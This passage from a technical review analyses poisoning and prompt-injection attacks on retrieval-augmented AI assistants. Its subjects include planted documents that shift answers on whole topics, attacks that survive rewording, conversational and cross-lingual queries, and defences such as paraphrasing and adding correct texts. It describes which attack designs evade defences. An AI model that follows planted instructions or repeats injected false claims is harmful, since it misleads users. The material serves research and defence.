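| The public ranking model used in the attack | 45 points | 37 points |
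| Contriever | 26 points | 22 points |
| ANCE | 20 points | 21 points |
| DPR | 19 points | 16 points |

Gong and colleagues also ran a study with 54 students, half of whom used a poisoned system. On a scale from 0 (strongly opposed) to 1 (strongly in favour), average support for people becoming vegetarian was 0.61 in the poisoned group and 0.45 in the other. For colonising space, where the attack aimed to reduce support, the averages were 0.59 in the poisoned group and 0.76 in the other. Each group had only 27 people, and they gave their opinions only after using the system, so some of the difference may have existed beforehand.

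### Working through neighbouring subtopics

*DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) is a follow-up that widens the target again, aiming to shift answers on a root topic and on the subjects around it. In its example, an attacker who wants people to believe in an AI bubble can influence answers about Microsoft's shares, returns on investment and the dot-com crash without targeting the question "Is there an AI bubble in the stock market?"

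The researchers chose 40 root topics from ProCon.org and from Wikipedia's most-edited pages. GPT-5-mini expanded each into a tree of subtopics. The researchers kept the subtopics that matched a Wikipedia entry and wrote one question for each. This gave 5,843 questions, an average of 146 per root topic. The corpus held 679,402 chunks taken from web search results for those questions. The attacker could plant ten documents per root topic, each with up to 500 tokens of persuasive text and up to 100 tokens of edits to help retrieval. The system retrieved five texts per question. The attacker had no access to the system's retriever or generator and used a public retriever and Llama 3 8B as surrogates.

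With about 15 questions for every document, the attacker has to decide which questions each document should cover. Ben-Tov and Sharif showed that this covering problem is NP-hard. DiscourseFlip approximates a solution with a graph of subtopics. It links two subtopics if searches for them return overlapping documents, or if a language model finds a causal or logical connection between them. An agent writes a document for one central cluster of subtopics and uses the surrogate generator to check whether the answers lean the way the attacker wants. It then extends the document to neighbouring clusters, undoing any extension that weakens the effect on the central subtopics.

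The table shows results with Llama 3.1 as the generator. The comparison attack is Topic-FlipRAG, adapted to the same budget of ten documents. In each cell, the first figure is for attacks in favour of the topic and the second for attacks against it. An answer "moved" if its stance shifted towards the attacker's.

| Retriever | DiscourseFlip: planted text retrieved | DiscourseFlip: answers moved | Topic-FlipRAG: planted text retrieved | Topic-FlipRAG: answers moved |
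|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 44% / 39% | 27% / 33% | 20% / 24% | 9% / 13% |
| DPR | 23% / 21% | 14% / 17% | 5% / 8% | 5% / 7% |
| Qwen-Embedding | 16% / 13% | 12% / 14% | 1% / 1% | 5% / 5% |

The bottom row shows that the measure also counts changes the attack didn't cause. With Qwen-Embedding, Topic-FlipRAG's documents reached the generator for about 1% of the questions, yet 5% of the answers moved towards the attacker's stance. Nearly 4% of the answers must have moved for some other reason, even though the researchers had switched off random sampling in the generator. DiscourseFlip's 12% and 14% with the same retriever probably include a similar share of these changes.

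The discrepancy is larger in a separate test on the political topics, where 53% of answers moved although only 33% of questions retrieved a planted text. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but the two percentages may have different denominators there, since the attack first sets aside questions that the system already answers in the attacker's favour.

Gong and colleagues also report an average stance variation, which ranges from 5.8% to 25.6% for DiscourseFlip with Llama 3.1. *Topic-FlipRAG* uses the same name for a different score. Gong and colleagues' score is signed, so shifts away from the attacker's stance lower it, and they don't state whether 100% means one step on the stance scale or two. Their 25.6% therefore can't be ranked against the 0.49 in *Topic-FlipRAG*.

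The claim that DiscourseFlip needs few planted documents also needs correcting. The researchers report 6.8 per 100 questions, against 20 for UniC-RAG, a gradient-based attack, and 500 for PoisonedRAG. The 6.8 comes from dividing ten documents by all 146 questions the attacker targeted. With BGE and Llama 3.1, the attack needs 21 to 25 documents per 100 changed answers.

The user study was better designed than the earlier one because it measured opinions before and after participants used the system. It divided 81 students into three groups and used two root topics, Joe Biden and LeBron James. About half of those who used the manipulated system shifted towards the attacker's stance, by an average of 23 to 24%, while opinions in the group that used the clean system stayed largely stable. The third group was asked to look for manipulation and identified the right target in 22% of cases for Biden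 and 7% for James.

### What access to the retriever adds

Attackers who have the retriever's parameters can tune each passage to the questions they have collected, as GASLITE does. Ben-Tov and Sharif built its passages from a sample of queries on one subject and tested them on other queries on the same subject. The planted passages made up no more than about 0.0001% of the corpus, or roughly ten passages for MS-MARCO. Against most of the nine retrievers they tested, at least one planted passage reached the top ten for 61% to 100% of the unseen queries. This is the only result here on topic questions that the attacker hadn't collected. But the test measured only retrieval, not whether the passages changed the system's answers, and the attacker tuned the passages separately for each retriever.

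Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UniC-RAG*, target questions that don't even share a topic. They picked 500 questions at random from each set and planted 100 passages to cover all 500. The attacker has the retriever's parameters but can't read the corpus. The attacker wants the same kind of output for every question, by default a link to the attacker's website. Geng and colleagues also tested attacks meant to produce harmful computer commands or refusals to answer. They counted the default attack as successful if the link appeared in the response, so its success rate doesn't measure false answers or opinions.

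Each passage has two parts, as in PoisonedRAG, and the attack optimises only the part meant for retrieval. The attack groups questions by similarity and uses one passage for about five of them. The system used Contriever to retrieve five texts and Llama 3 8B to generate answers. For the last two columns, GPT-4o-mini reworded the questions after Geng and colleagues had built the passages.

| Question set | Retrieved, original | Success, original | Retrieved, reworded | Success, reworded |
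|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 94% | 82% | 90% | 76% |
| HotpotQA | 100% | 91% | 100% | 91% |
| MS-MARCO | 84% | 73% | 69% | 53% |
| Wikipedia (47.8 million chunks) | 88% | 68% | 87% | 61% |

The HotpotQA row is weaker evidence of broad coverage than it seems, because poisoned passages on that dataset are often retrieved for questions they were not written for. Geng and colleagues also planted 100 PoisonedRAG passages, each written for one of the 500 questions. On Natural Questions, MS-MARCO and Wikipedia, 16% or 17% of all 500 questions retrieved one of these passages, slightly under the 20% that were targeted. On HotpotQA, 69% did. Contriever's use of the dot product may be partly responsible for the extra retrievals.

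Geng and colleagues also report high success with other retrievers, but in each case the attacker had that retriever's parameters. *DiscourseFlip* tested UniC-RAG without that access, adapting it to an opinion task and optimising only on the surrogate. The resulting passages were retrieved for 10% to 12% of questions with BGE and 2% to 4% with DPR and Qwen-Embedding. Each passage also had to serve about 15 questions instead of five, so the tests differ in more than access to the retriever's parameters.

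DIGA, which Xu and colleagues list as *Influential Tokens*, aims to create passages that many queries will retrieve, without using gradients. Its genetic algorithm scores a pool of candidate texts by their similarity to the queries, then recombines and alters the best ones, favouring tokens that have a large effect on the embedding. This takes much less computation than a gradient search, but later work reports low retrieval rates for DIGA's passages.

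### Whether success falls as the topic widens

The centroid formula predicts that a passage will match its questions less well on average when it covers more of them or when they are less similar. Geng and colleagues tested the effect of similarity almost in isolation by assigning the 500 questions to the 100 passages in several ways and leaving the rest of the attack unchanged. The table gives the share of questions that retrieved a planted passage in the top five.

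| Question set | Random groups of five | Similar questions, unequal groups (k-means) | Similar questions, groups of about five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 72% | 82% | 94% |
| HotpotQA | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 61% | 69% | 84% |
| Wikipedia | 63% | 77% | 88% |

Outside HotpotQA, grouping similar questions raised retrieval by 22 to 25 points compared with random groups of the same size. This agrees with the formula, although Contriever's dot product breaks one of the formula's assumptions.

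The k-means method used for comparison groups similar questions but lets some groups grow large. Geng and colleagues looked at two of its groups on HotpotQA, with 54 questions between them, and the two passages written for these groups were retrieved for only 54% of the questions. Part of the shortfall comes from testing the two passages without the other 98, which would have been retrieved for some of the missed questions. In another test, they gave the same 100 passages more and more questions to cover, and retrieval fell gradually, as the formula predicts. They report over 90% retrieval and success with as many as 2,000 questions, or 20 per passage.

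The questions that Gong and colleagues collected for *Topic-FlipRAG* allow a rough estimate of how well one passage can cover a topic. The ProCon questions have an average similarity to one another of about 0.7, so the best average similarity that one passage could reach with 40 of them is √((1 + 39 × 0.7)/40), or 0.84. A second collection of 29 topics, built from MS-MARCO searches and deliberately varied, has about 22 questions per topic and an average similarity of about 0.5, which gives 0.72. On that collection, Gong and colleagues edited one text per topic, using the gradients of the ranking model itself. The text rose by 521 places on average but reached the top 50 for only 18% of the questions. Covering a wide topic with one passage was therefore hard even with full access to the model, though the formula's ceiling may not have been the reason, because the edited text started near the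 bottom of the top 1,000 and could change only a little.

The ProCon and DiscourseFlip tests also suggest that the attack succeeds less often on wider question sets, once their scores are made comparable. Both papers report a "ranking attack success rate", but the 2025 paper counts a planted document as a success if it rises in the ranking at all, while the 2026 paper counts questions with a planted document in the top five. For ProCon, the change in the top three results is a better basis for comparison. With the DPR retriever, the share of texts on the attacker's side rose by 16 to 19 points, which is possible only if planted documents entered the top three for at least 16% of the questions. With the same retriever on the wider question sets, Topic-FlipRAG's documents reached the top five for 5% to 8% of questions.

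That is a drop of at least half, but width is only one of the causes. The researchers adapted Topic-FlipRAG by splitting each root topic's questions among the ten documents at random, and experiments with UniC-RAG show how much random grouping weakens an attack. DiscourseFlip, which groups related subtopics, reached 21% to 23% of the questions under the same conditions.

More documents strengthen the attack, with diminishing returns. When Gong and colleagues raised DiscourseFlip's budget from 5 documents to 15, its signed stance score rose from 13.8% to 25.4%, but 20 documents raised it only to 28.6%. They suggest that the first documents cover the central subtopics and later ones cover outlying subtopics, which add less to the average.

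Increasing the number of texts retrieved per question from one to nine raised the share of questions that retrieved a planted document from 17% to 42%. But the stance score peaked at 20.4% with seven texts and fell to 18.0% with nine, probably because the additional clean texts diluted the planted ones, as noted earlier for specific passages.

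## Questions asked in the middle of a conversation or in another language

All the attacks so far target questions that make sense on their own. People talking to an assistant often leave out what they have already mentioned, and they may use a different language from the planted passage.

### How a follow-up question becomes a query

Suppose a resident asks the council's assistant who built Marrow Hill library, and the assistant replies that a local trust built it in 1962. The resident then types "and who runs it now?" If the retriever received only these five words, BM25 would find no rare word to match, and the question's embedding would be about as close to a page about the swimming pool as to one about the library.

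Many assistants have a language model rewrite the last turn before searching, using the earlier conversation to fill in what is missing. The rewriter might produce "Who runs Marrow Hill library now?" or "Which organisation currently manages Marrow Hill library?" The user typed neither of these, but the retriever ranks chunks against whichever one the rewriter produces. A passage that an attacker built around "Who is in charge of Marrow Hill library?" therefore has to match the rewriter's wording.

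Let u be the user's last turn, h the earlier conversation and W(h, u) the rewritten query. The attacker's average over queries then becomes an average over conversations:

E over (h, u) of [ Ret(W(h, u), Γ) × Gen(h, u, Γ) ]

Retrieval depends on the rewritten query, while the generator may receive the conversation and the user's own words. A conversation can therefore weaken an attack during retrieval or generation.

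Rewriting could also help the attacker. The rewriter might turn "Who runs it now?", "who's in charge these days?" and "is it still the trust?" into nearly the same full question, leaving fewer wordings to cover. But it may also carry over details from earlier turns, such as the 1962 trust, or take "it" to mean the trust rather than the library. That misreading would probably make the search miss both the planted passage and the council's own page.

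### AuthChain after three rounds of dialogue

In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang and colleagues tested AuthChain and two older attacks on questions asked at the end of a conversation. The older attacks were HijackRAG, which combines a copy of the question with an instruction to give the attacker's answer, and PoisonedRAG, which presents a false account. For each target question, a language model wrote three rounds of dialogue leading up to it. The researchers joined these as context and then asked the question in its original wording. Each attack planted one passage per question, and GPT-3.5 generated the answers. Each cell gives the success rate without the conversation and then with it.

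| Question set | AuthChain | PoisonedRAG | HijackRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 90% → 61% | 69% → 27% | 57% → 48% |
| MS-MARCO | 74% → 54% | 47% → 16% | 39% → 28% |
| Natural Questions | 74% → 57% | 54% → 24% | 40% → 29% |

In a conversation, AuthChain lost an average of 22 points, PoisonedRAG 34 and HijackRAG 10, even though the target question kept its exact wording. With the same generator, AuthChain had lost at most two points when the questions were paraphrased.

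Chang and colleagues suggest that the earlier turns may support the correct answer and offset part of the poisoning. They didn't test this, and they report no retrieval rates for the conversations. They also don't describe a rewriting step or say whether the retriever received only the last question or the whole dialogue.

If the retriever received only the last question, its query was unchanged and it returned the same chunks as before, so the entire drop in attack success would have come from the generator. When the retriever returned the poisoned passage, the generator would then have given the false answer about 62% of the time on HotpotQA, down from 92%, and about 60% of the time on the other two datasets, down from about 80%.

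If the retriever received the whole dialogue, the query was long and covered several points, so the poisoned passage may often have dropped out of the results. The question copied into the passage would also have matched a much smaller part of the query, which could explain why PoisonedRAG lost so much. But HijackRAG also copies the question and lost the least, so retrieval is probably not the full explanation.

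The differences between the attacks fit the researchers' explanation fairly well. PoisonedRAG depends on the generator accepting a false account, so earlier turns that support the truth should weaken it. HijackRAG uses an instruction, which doesn't have to be more believable than a competing claim. It also started with the lowest success rate on all three sets, so its rate had less room to fall.

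### A test in which the system rewrites the last turn

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) included a rewriter. For each of 100 target questions from Natural Questions, a language model used the question and its correct answer to write a five-turn conversation. The first four turns mention the people and things in the question and include the assistant's replies. In the fifth, the user asks for the same information as the target question, but in clearly different words and with pronouns or similar expressions in place of names.

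A model rewrote this last turn so that it made sense alone, staying as close as possible to the user's wording. Contriever then retrieved five texts for the rewritten query. The generator received the whole conversation, the five texts and the last turn as the user typed it. The attackers wrote their passages for the original target question without knowing about the conversation.

The table compares seven attacks with and without the conversation, with GPT-4o-mini as the generator. AGGD is a variant of white-box PoisonedRAG that searches for retrieval text more efficiently. The prompt injection attacks replace PoisonedRAG's false account with an instruction to give the attacker's answer to the target question. The planted share is again the F1 score, and its values show that the attackers planted five passages per question.

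| Attack | Success, question alone | Success, conversation | Planted share of top five, question alone | Planted share, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 44% | 96% | 65% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 64% | 38% | 96% | 58% |
| AGGD | 51% | 30% | 78% | 52% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 48% | 95% | 64% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% | 34% | 86% | 49% |
| Prompt injection, black-box | 94% | 17% | 91% | 52% |
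| Prompt injection, white-box | 97% | 16% | 93% | 47% |

All seven attacks lost between 26 and 46 points of their share of the top five. Ordinary paraphrasing had a much smaller effect in the same benchmark, where black-box PoisonedRAG's success stayed at 62% after GPT-4o-mini reworded the questions. The difference is probably due to the instructions for writing the conversations, which required the last turn to differ from the target question in wording and structure. The rewriter then had to preserve that wording and fill in only what was missing.

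For both versions of PoisonedRAG and for AGGD, attack success fell roughly in line with the share of retrieved passages that were planted. Black-box PoisonedRAG, for example, kept 68% of its places in the top five and 71% of its success. The retrieval of fewer planted passages could explain the whole drop in success for these three attacks.

The prompt injection attacks kept more than half of their places in the top five but less than a fifth of their success, so lost places alone can't explain the drop. A likely reason is that their instruction refers to the target question, while the generator received a last turn with the names removed and the sentence rearranged. HijackRAG, which also relies on an instruction, lost little in the test by Chang and colleagues, where the last turn was the target question word for word. The two tests used different attacks and generators, so the comparison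 only suggests that instructions depend on the exact wording.

The results also bear on the untested claim that CorruptRAG-AK should work for more questions than the template-based CorruptRAG-AS. In the conversations, AK led by 14 points with GPT-4o-mini and also led with each of the six other generators. Much of this lead came from retrieval, since AK's passages took 64% of the top five places and AS's took 49%. The test questions still asked for the same fact, so the results support the claim that AK tolerates new wordings, but not the stronger claim that it affects questions with different answers.

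### A changed query or a history that favours the truth

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reduced success to rewriting, which makes the query match the planted passages less closely. The fall in planted share supports this explanation for retrieval. But the conversations also made the system worse at answering questions in general, which affects how to interpret the success rates.

Some of the benchmark's other results show this incidentally. Three further attacks try to make the system refuse to answer when a question contains a trigger phrase. In the conversation test, almost none of their passages reached the top five, so these runs approximate an unattacked system. GPT-4o-mini answered 66% to 76% of the questions correctly there, compared with 97% without a conversation or an attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 21% to 25% correctly in the conversations and refused to answer about 70%.

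The trigger phrases may have caused some of the refusals. Zhang and colleagues found that adding triggers often made the model reply that it didn't know, even though they had selected questions that did not get this reply when asked without a conversation. The attacks on specific answers also used a different set of questions, so these figures are only a rough guide to how the system would have answered those questions.

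Earlier turns that contain the correct answer are less likely to explain the benchmark's results, because Claude should have answered more than a quarter of the questions correctly if those turns had stated the answer plainly. But the generator was told to answer from the supplied context, so it may have ignored the earlier turns. The explanation may still hold for the test by Chang and colleagues, which used different dialogues and a different generator.

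Even when an attack failed, the user often didn't get the right answer. With GPT-4.1 as the generator, black-box prompt injection succeeded in only 4% of the conversations, but the system answered correctly in just 10%. The other 86% of responses contained neither the attacker's answer nor the correct one. With the same generator, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded in 26% of the conversations and the system answered correctly in 38%, which leaves 36% with neither answer.

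The choice of generator made a large difference to the attack's success but not to retrieval. Black-box PoisonedRAG's planted share was between 65% and 69% with all seven generators, as expected if the search hardly depends on which model writes the answer. The attack's success rate ranged from 26% with GPT-4.1 to 46% with GPT-4.1-nano.

Neither experiment separates the effect of the changed query from that of the earlier turns. Doing so would take four versions of the same test:

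| Search query | Generator sees no earlier turns | Generator sees the earlier turns |
|---|---|---|
| Original target question | The usual test of an attack | Effect of the earlier turns alone |
| Rewritten last turn | Effect of the changed query alone | Both effects together |

Zhang and colleagues ran the first and last of these. Chang and colleagues ran the first and, if their retriever received only the last question, the one with the original question and the earlier turns. Subtracting one paper's results from the other's would not fill the gap, because the tests differed in other ways. For PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, the test without a described rewriting step produced the larger loss, 30 points compared with 18, but it planted one passage instead of five and used GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4o-mini. With a single planted passage, the generator also reads up to four unpoisoned texts,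 and a history that supports the correct answer adds to evidence that is already stronger.

Both tests also fail to measure how a false answer early in a conversation could help the attacker later. A language model wrote the earlier turns in advance, so the assistant's replies in them did not come from the poisoned system, as they would in a real conversation. If a resident asks when the library closes on Saturdays and the assistant answers "noon", the false answer becomes part of the history. When the resident then asks "so can I bring my books back at two?", the generator may say no even if the second search returns no planted passage. To measure this, a test would have to run the poisoned system from the first turn.

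### Why a retriever may favour the language of the question

Suppose the council publishes in English and Welsh, and a resident asks in Welsh when the library closes on Saturdays. A word-matching retriever can match little of that query to an English passage except names and numbers, because the words differ ("library" is "llyfrgell" in Welsh). A multilingual embedding model can match the two languages because it is trained to place texts with the same meaning close together.

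In one common form of training, the model receives an English sentence a, its Welsh translation b and a batch of other Welsh sentences. Training then tries to reduce

loss = −log [ e^(sim(a, b)/τ) / Σ e^(sim(a, b′)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over every Welsh sentence b′ in the batch, including the translation, and τ is a positive constant. The loss gets smaller as the English sentence becomes more similar to its translation than to the other Welsh sentences.

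This training doesn't necessarily remove a preference for texts in the same language. Suppose that the similarity of two texts is a score for how well their meanings match, plus a bonus λ if they are in the same language. In the batch above, the English sentence gets no bonus with any Welsh sentence, so λ has no effect on the loss and training doesn't push it down. But when the model later ranks a corpus containing both languages for a Welsh question, only the Welsh pages get the bonus. Real models train on more varied data, which may shrink the bonus, and real embeddings don't separate meaning from language so neatly. The example only shows how a model can be good at recognising translations and still favour the language of the question.

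### The four combinations of passage and question

Whether a planted passage reaches the top-k depends on the other texts in the corpus as well as on the language bonus. As an invented example, suppose the passage and the question can each be in English or Welsh, and ten English pages and two Welsh pages give the library's opening hours. Each page scores 0.76 for similarity in meaning to the question, the planted passage scores 0.80, the language bonus is 0.06 and the system retrieves five texts. Each cell gives the planted passage's similarity, the threshold and the margin.

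| | Question in English | Question in Welsh |
|---|---|---|
| Planted passage in English | 0.86 − 0.82 = 0.04 | 0.80 − 0.76 = 0.04 |
| Planted passage in Welsh | 0.80 − 0.82 = −0.02 | 0.86 − 0.76 = 0.10 |

The Welsh passage has the largest margin for the Welsh question because only two honest pages are in Welsh and get the bonus, so the fifth-best honest text is an English page without it. The English passage also reaches the top five for the Welsh question, because the English pages it has to beat don't get the bonus either. The Welsh passage fails for the English question because ten English pages get the bonus and it doesn't.

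If the council translated all ten English pages, the threshold for the Welsh question would rise to 0.82. The English passage would fall below it, and the Welsh passage's margin would shrink to 0.04. On these assumptions, people who ask in a language with few pages are more exposed to passages planted in either language. A retriever that handles Welsh badly could change this, because it might give a low score even to a passage that answers the question directly.

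An attacker who expects questions in both English and Welsh gains little by preparing for more English wordings. Like invented paraphrases that differ from what users type, they bring the passage only slightly closer to the Welsh question. A passage aimed at a Welsh paraphrase would probably do much better. An attacker who publishes the same claim in several languages, as some influence campaigns do, doesn't depend on retrieval across languages.

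Some systems translate every question into one language before searching. The attacker then has to match the translator's wording, just as they have to match the rewriter's wording in a conversation. If the translations were good, these systems would retrieve passages planted in that language for questions asked in any language.

Once the system has retrieved passages in both languages, the generator may have to compare a poisoned English passage giving the time as "noon" with two Welsh pages giving it as four o'clock, and then answer in Welsh. It could favour the Welsh pages because they are in the user's language, or the English one because the model handles English better. Scoring is also harder, because searching answers for "noon" would miss the Welsh "hanner dydd" and count a successful attack as a failure. A bilingual person or a language model would need to judge the answers.

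### The test on mMARCO

Chen and colleagues repeated their PoisonArena comparison of competing attacks using mMARCO, a multilingual, machine-translated version of MS-MARCO. They report that the trends from the English experiments, such as attacks succeeding less often when rivals targeted the same question, were consistent across languages.

These trends describe how attacks compare with each other, and they could hold whether or not the planted passages were in the same language as the questions. The summary of the result doesn't specify which was tested. mMARCO has both questions and passages in each language, so it allows a complete test within one language as well as a mixed one. If each test used only one language, the result extends the English findings to the two combinations where passage and question match. Consistent trends alone don't show how often an English passage is retrieved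 for a question in another language, or how often it changes the answer.

Translated benchmarks have a further weakness. mMARCO's questions are translations of searches that people typed in English, and speakers of another language might ask for the same fact quite differently. The questions and passages were both machine-translated, so they may also share word choices that make them easier to match than texts people wrote independently.

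Most of the published success rates for these attacks come from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, which are English collections, so the results belong in the cell where both passage and question are in English. To fill in the other three, a researcher could plant a false claim in only one language, ask about it in both, and then repeat the test with the same claim planted only in the other language. Native speakers should write the questions, and the researcher should report the retrieval rate separately from the generator's answers. Repeating the test with more of the honest pages translated would also show whether a fuller corpus in the user's language keeps foreign-language passages out, as it does in the invented figures.

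## Rewording, repeated searching and fuller corpora as defences

An operator can influence whether a planted passage reaches the top-k by changing the query that the retriever receives or the legitimate texts that compete with the passage. The system can reword every question before searching, so that a passage built around one wording is compared with a different one. The operator can also add correct texts about the facts that matter, which raises the score the passage needs to reach the top-k.

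### Rewording the question, the retrieved texts or both

In the simplest rewording defence, a language model paraphrases the question and the system searches with the paraphrase. Zou and colleagues tried this against PoisonedRAG and judged it insufficient. Retrieval works the same whether the user or the system changed the wording, so the earlier results on reworded questions apply here too. However, the operator's model will tend to produce complete, tidy questions, and practice paraphrases that an attacker writes with a similar model may be closer to those questions than to what residents type.

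The system can instead paraphrase the retrieved texts before the generator reads them. This doesn't change which texts are retrieved, and it can break up text whose influence depends on exact words, such as an optimised string or a copy of the question. But a faithful paraphrase of "Marrow Hill library closes at noon on Saturdays" keeps the noon closing time. The paraphrasing model also reads the planted passage, so an instruction in the passage might influence that model.

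Hu and colleagues compared these options against Confundo, their attack trained to withstand rewording, with Llama 3 8B as the generator.

| What the system paraphrased | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% |
| The question | 81% |
| The retrieved texts | 76% |
| Both | 73% |

If the two measures worked independently, combining them would reduce attack success to 88% × (81/88) × (76/88), or 70%. The measured 73% is close to that, so the measures seem to stop mostly different attacks. Even with both in place, about five in six of the previously successful attacks still succeed. With Qwen3 8B as the generator, success fell only from 88% to 83%. Reranking the retrieved texts with a second model, which many products already do, brought it to 78%.

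The 12-point gain from paraphrasing the retrieved texts may come partly from how the test was scored. Hu and colleagues trained Confundo by checking whether the attacker's exact answer appeared in the output. If they scored this test the same way, and the paraphrase changed "noon" to "12 pm", the generator could repeat the false time and the attack would still count as a failure.

Rewording questions is a weak defence against Confundo because its training included paraphrases. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues covers attacks without that training, and rewording did little against those either. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased each question for both the retriever and the generator. On MS-MARCO, the success rate of white-box PoisonedRAG fell from 78% to 65%, one of the larger drops. The success rate of the template-based CorruptRAG-AS rose from 89% to 96% on Natural Questions and from 84% to 94%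 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. These rises fit the earlier point that rewording can bring a query closer to a planted passage.

#### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Hu and colleagues report only attack success, so their test doesn't measure how many ordinary questions the system failed to answer correctly because of paraphrasing. The benchmark allows an indirect estimate, because one of its three trigger-phrase attacks, Phantom, got no passage into the top five in the default set-up. Those runs therefore approximate an unattacked system. Averaged over the five question sets, the system answered 98% of the questions correctly without paraphrasing and 80% with it. It refused to answer most of the questions it no longer got right.

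That 18-point loss probably overstates the harm from rewording. As in the conversation test, the trigger phrases may have caused some of the refusals, and Zhang and colleagues had screened out refusals only for the original wordings. Still, even a third of that loss would exceed what rewording gained against most of the attacks meant to produce false answers.

Each option also takes time and computation. Paraphrasing the question adds one short call to a language model. Paraphrasing five retrieved chunks of 800 tokens each requires the model to write about 4,000 tokens for every question, usually far more than the answer. An operator could paraphrase the whole corpus once, before indexing it, but the retriever would then search the paraphrases, and any error in them would become permanent.

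### Searching with several paraphrases

A system can also search with several paraphrases of the query and merge the results. The effect depends mostly on the merging rule. This conclusion comes from arithmetic, because the defences that Hu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested don't use this method.

Suppose the system writes five paraphrases of the query, each drawn independently from the possible wordings, and that a narrow passage reaches the top-k for 20% of those wordings and a broad one for 80%. The table gives the chance that each passage remains after the results are merged.

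| Merging rule | Narrow passage | Broad passage |
|---|---|---|
| No merging, one paraphrase | 20% | 80% |
| Keep texts that any of the five searches found | 67% | Nearly 100% |
| Keep texts that at least three searches found | 6% | 94% |

Keeping every retrieved text gives both passages more chances to appear. It also brings in more honest texts, which may outweigh the false claim if the system passes them all to the generator. The majority rule nearly eliminates the narrow passage but helps the broad one. Because paraphrases from one model resemble each other, the searches aren't independent, and the real figures would lie closer to the first row.

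A third rule ranks every text by its average similarity to the paraphrases. With embeddings scaled to length 1, this gives the same ranking as a single search with the centroid of the paraphrases. An attacker who covers many wordings also aims close to that centroid. In the earlier example, any two paraphrases have a cosine similarity of 0.85. If the user types the exact wording that a narrow passage copies, that passage could score up to 1.00 in an ordinary search, and a broad passage aimed at the centre of very many wordings would score about 0.92. Averaging over that wording and four others lowers the narrow passage's score to (1 + 4 × 0.85)/5, or 0.88, while the broad passage stays at about 0.92.

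Averaging results across paraphrases removes the advantage of knowing the user's exact words, but it does little against an attacker who prepared for many wordings. It can also exclude legitimate texts. A council page that answers the question in unusual terms may come first for one paraphrase but drop out of the average, and the majority rule could discard it too.

Searching with five paraphrases takes one model call to write them and five searches. The searches can run in parallel, so the user mostly waits for the model. If the system also reranks each list of results, it does five times as much reranking.

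### Adding correct texts

Zhang and colleagues tested how adding correct texts about the target questions to the corpus affects attack success. For each of the 100 target questions in a set, GPT-4o-mini wrote either 5 or 30 texts supporting the correct answer. The attacker still planted five passages per question, and the system retrieved five texts. The table gives attack success on two of the five question sets.

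| Attack | Natural Questions, original | 5 added | 30 added | MS-MARCO, original | 5 added | 30 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 64% | 15% | 5% | 78% | 29% | 13% |
| Prompt injection, black-box | 94% | 16% | 8% | 90% | 33% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% | 14% | 0% | 76% | 7% | 2% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% | 96% | 66% | 44% |

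Adding five texts per question put 500 new texts in a corpus of 2.7 million, an increase of about 0.02%. This small addition mattered because retrieval from the original corpus returned only one text with the correct answer for most target questions.

The added texts displaced planted texts from the top five and contradicted those that remained. With five added texts, the black-box PoisonedRAG share of the top five fell from 96% to 48%. In the PoisonedRAG preprint, two planted texts among five still gave 76% success, whereas a similar share here gave 11%. The generators differed, but so did the other three texts, which in the expanded corpus mostly stated the right answer.

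CorruptRAG-AK, which restates the false claim as general knowledge, is the clear exception. With five added texts on Natural Questions, its passages made up 40% of the top five results, less than black-box PoisonedRAG's, yet it succeeded on 50% of the questions. Zhang and colleagues credit a design that makes each passage effective on its own. In their introduction they name CorruptRAG-AS as the attack that held up, but in their results AS's success rate collapsed and AK was the one that held up. Retrieving more texts didn't help against either version. In the corpus with five added texts, both succeeded more often as more texts were retrieved, while the other attacks did not, even though more of their planted passages were retrieved.

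#### How far the result carries over to a real corpus

Each added text began with an exact copy of the target question, as the planted passages did, so these additions were not an ordinary sample of what a fuller corpus would contain. The operator in this experiment knew which questions the attacker had chosen and how users would word them. A council could approximate this by publishing questions and answers about opening hours and fees, but it couldn't do so for every fact on its site. It would also have to keep the copies current, because if the library changed its hours, thirty outdated texts would mislead residents even without an attacker.

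The extra texts did improve accuracy when there was no attack. The system correctly answered 82% of the target questions from Natural Questions with the original corpus and 98% with five texts added per question.

They also made rewording more useful. The next table shows attack success with and without paraphrasing the question, averaged over the seven false-answer attacks and four question sets.

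| Corpus | Original question | Paraphrased question |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% | 84.0% |
| 5 correct texts added per question | 22.4% | 16.3% |
| 30 correct texts added per question | 7.7% | 5.5% |

Rewording removed 3% of the successful attacks in the original corpus and 28% in each of the expanded ones. This fits the earlier account of margins, in which the same loss of similarity pushes a passage out of the results only when strong competitors are close behind. Rewording also reduced accuracy less in the expanded corpora. In the Phantom runs, it lowered correct answers by 18 points with the original corpora but by only 2 points with five added texts. When several texts give the answer, even a clumsy paraphrase will probably retrieve one of them.

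The averages leave out BoolQ because its undefended figures look unreliable. In the BoolQ corpus with five added texts, a filter missed 99% of the retrieved black-box PoisonedRAG passages but seemed to cut the attack's success from 35% to 18%. A filter that removes almost nothing can't have caused that drop, so the runs with and without it must have differed in some other way.

Fuller corpora can also interfere with other defences. TrustRAG, a defence that Zhang and colleagues tested, groups the retrieved texts by similarity and discards groups that look planted. On Natural Questions with five added texts, it wrongly discarded 94% of the honest texts retrieved during the black-box PoisonedRAG attack. The honest texts all opened with the same question, which may have made them look like a coordinated attack. In the Phantom runs on that corpus, accuracy was 100% without TrustRAG and 72% with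 it.

### Wrong answers that a defence introduces

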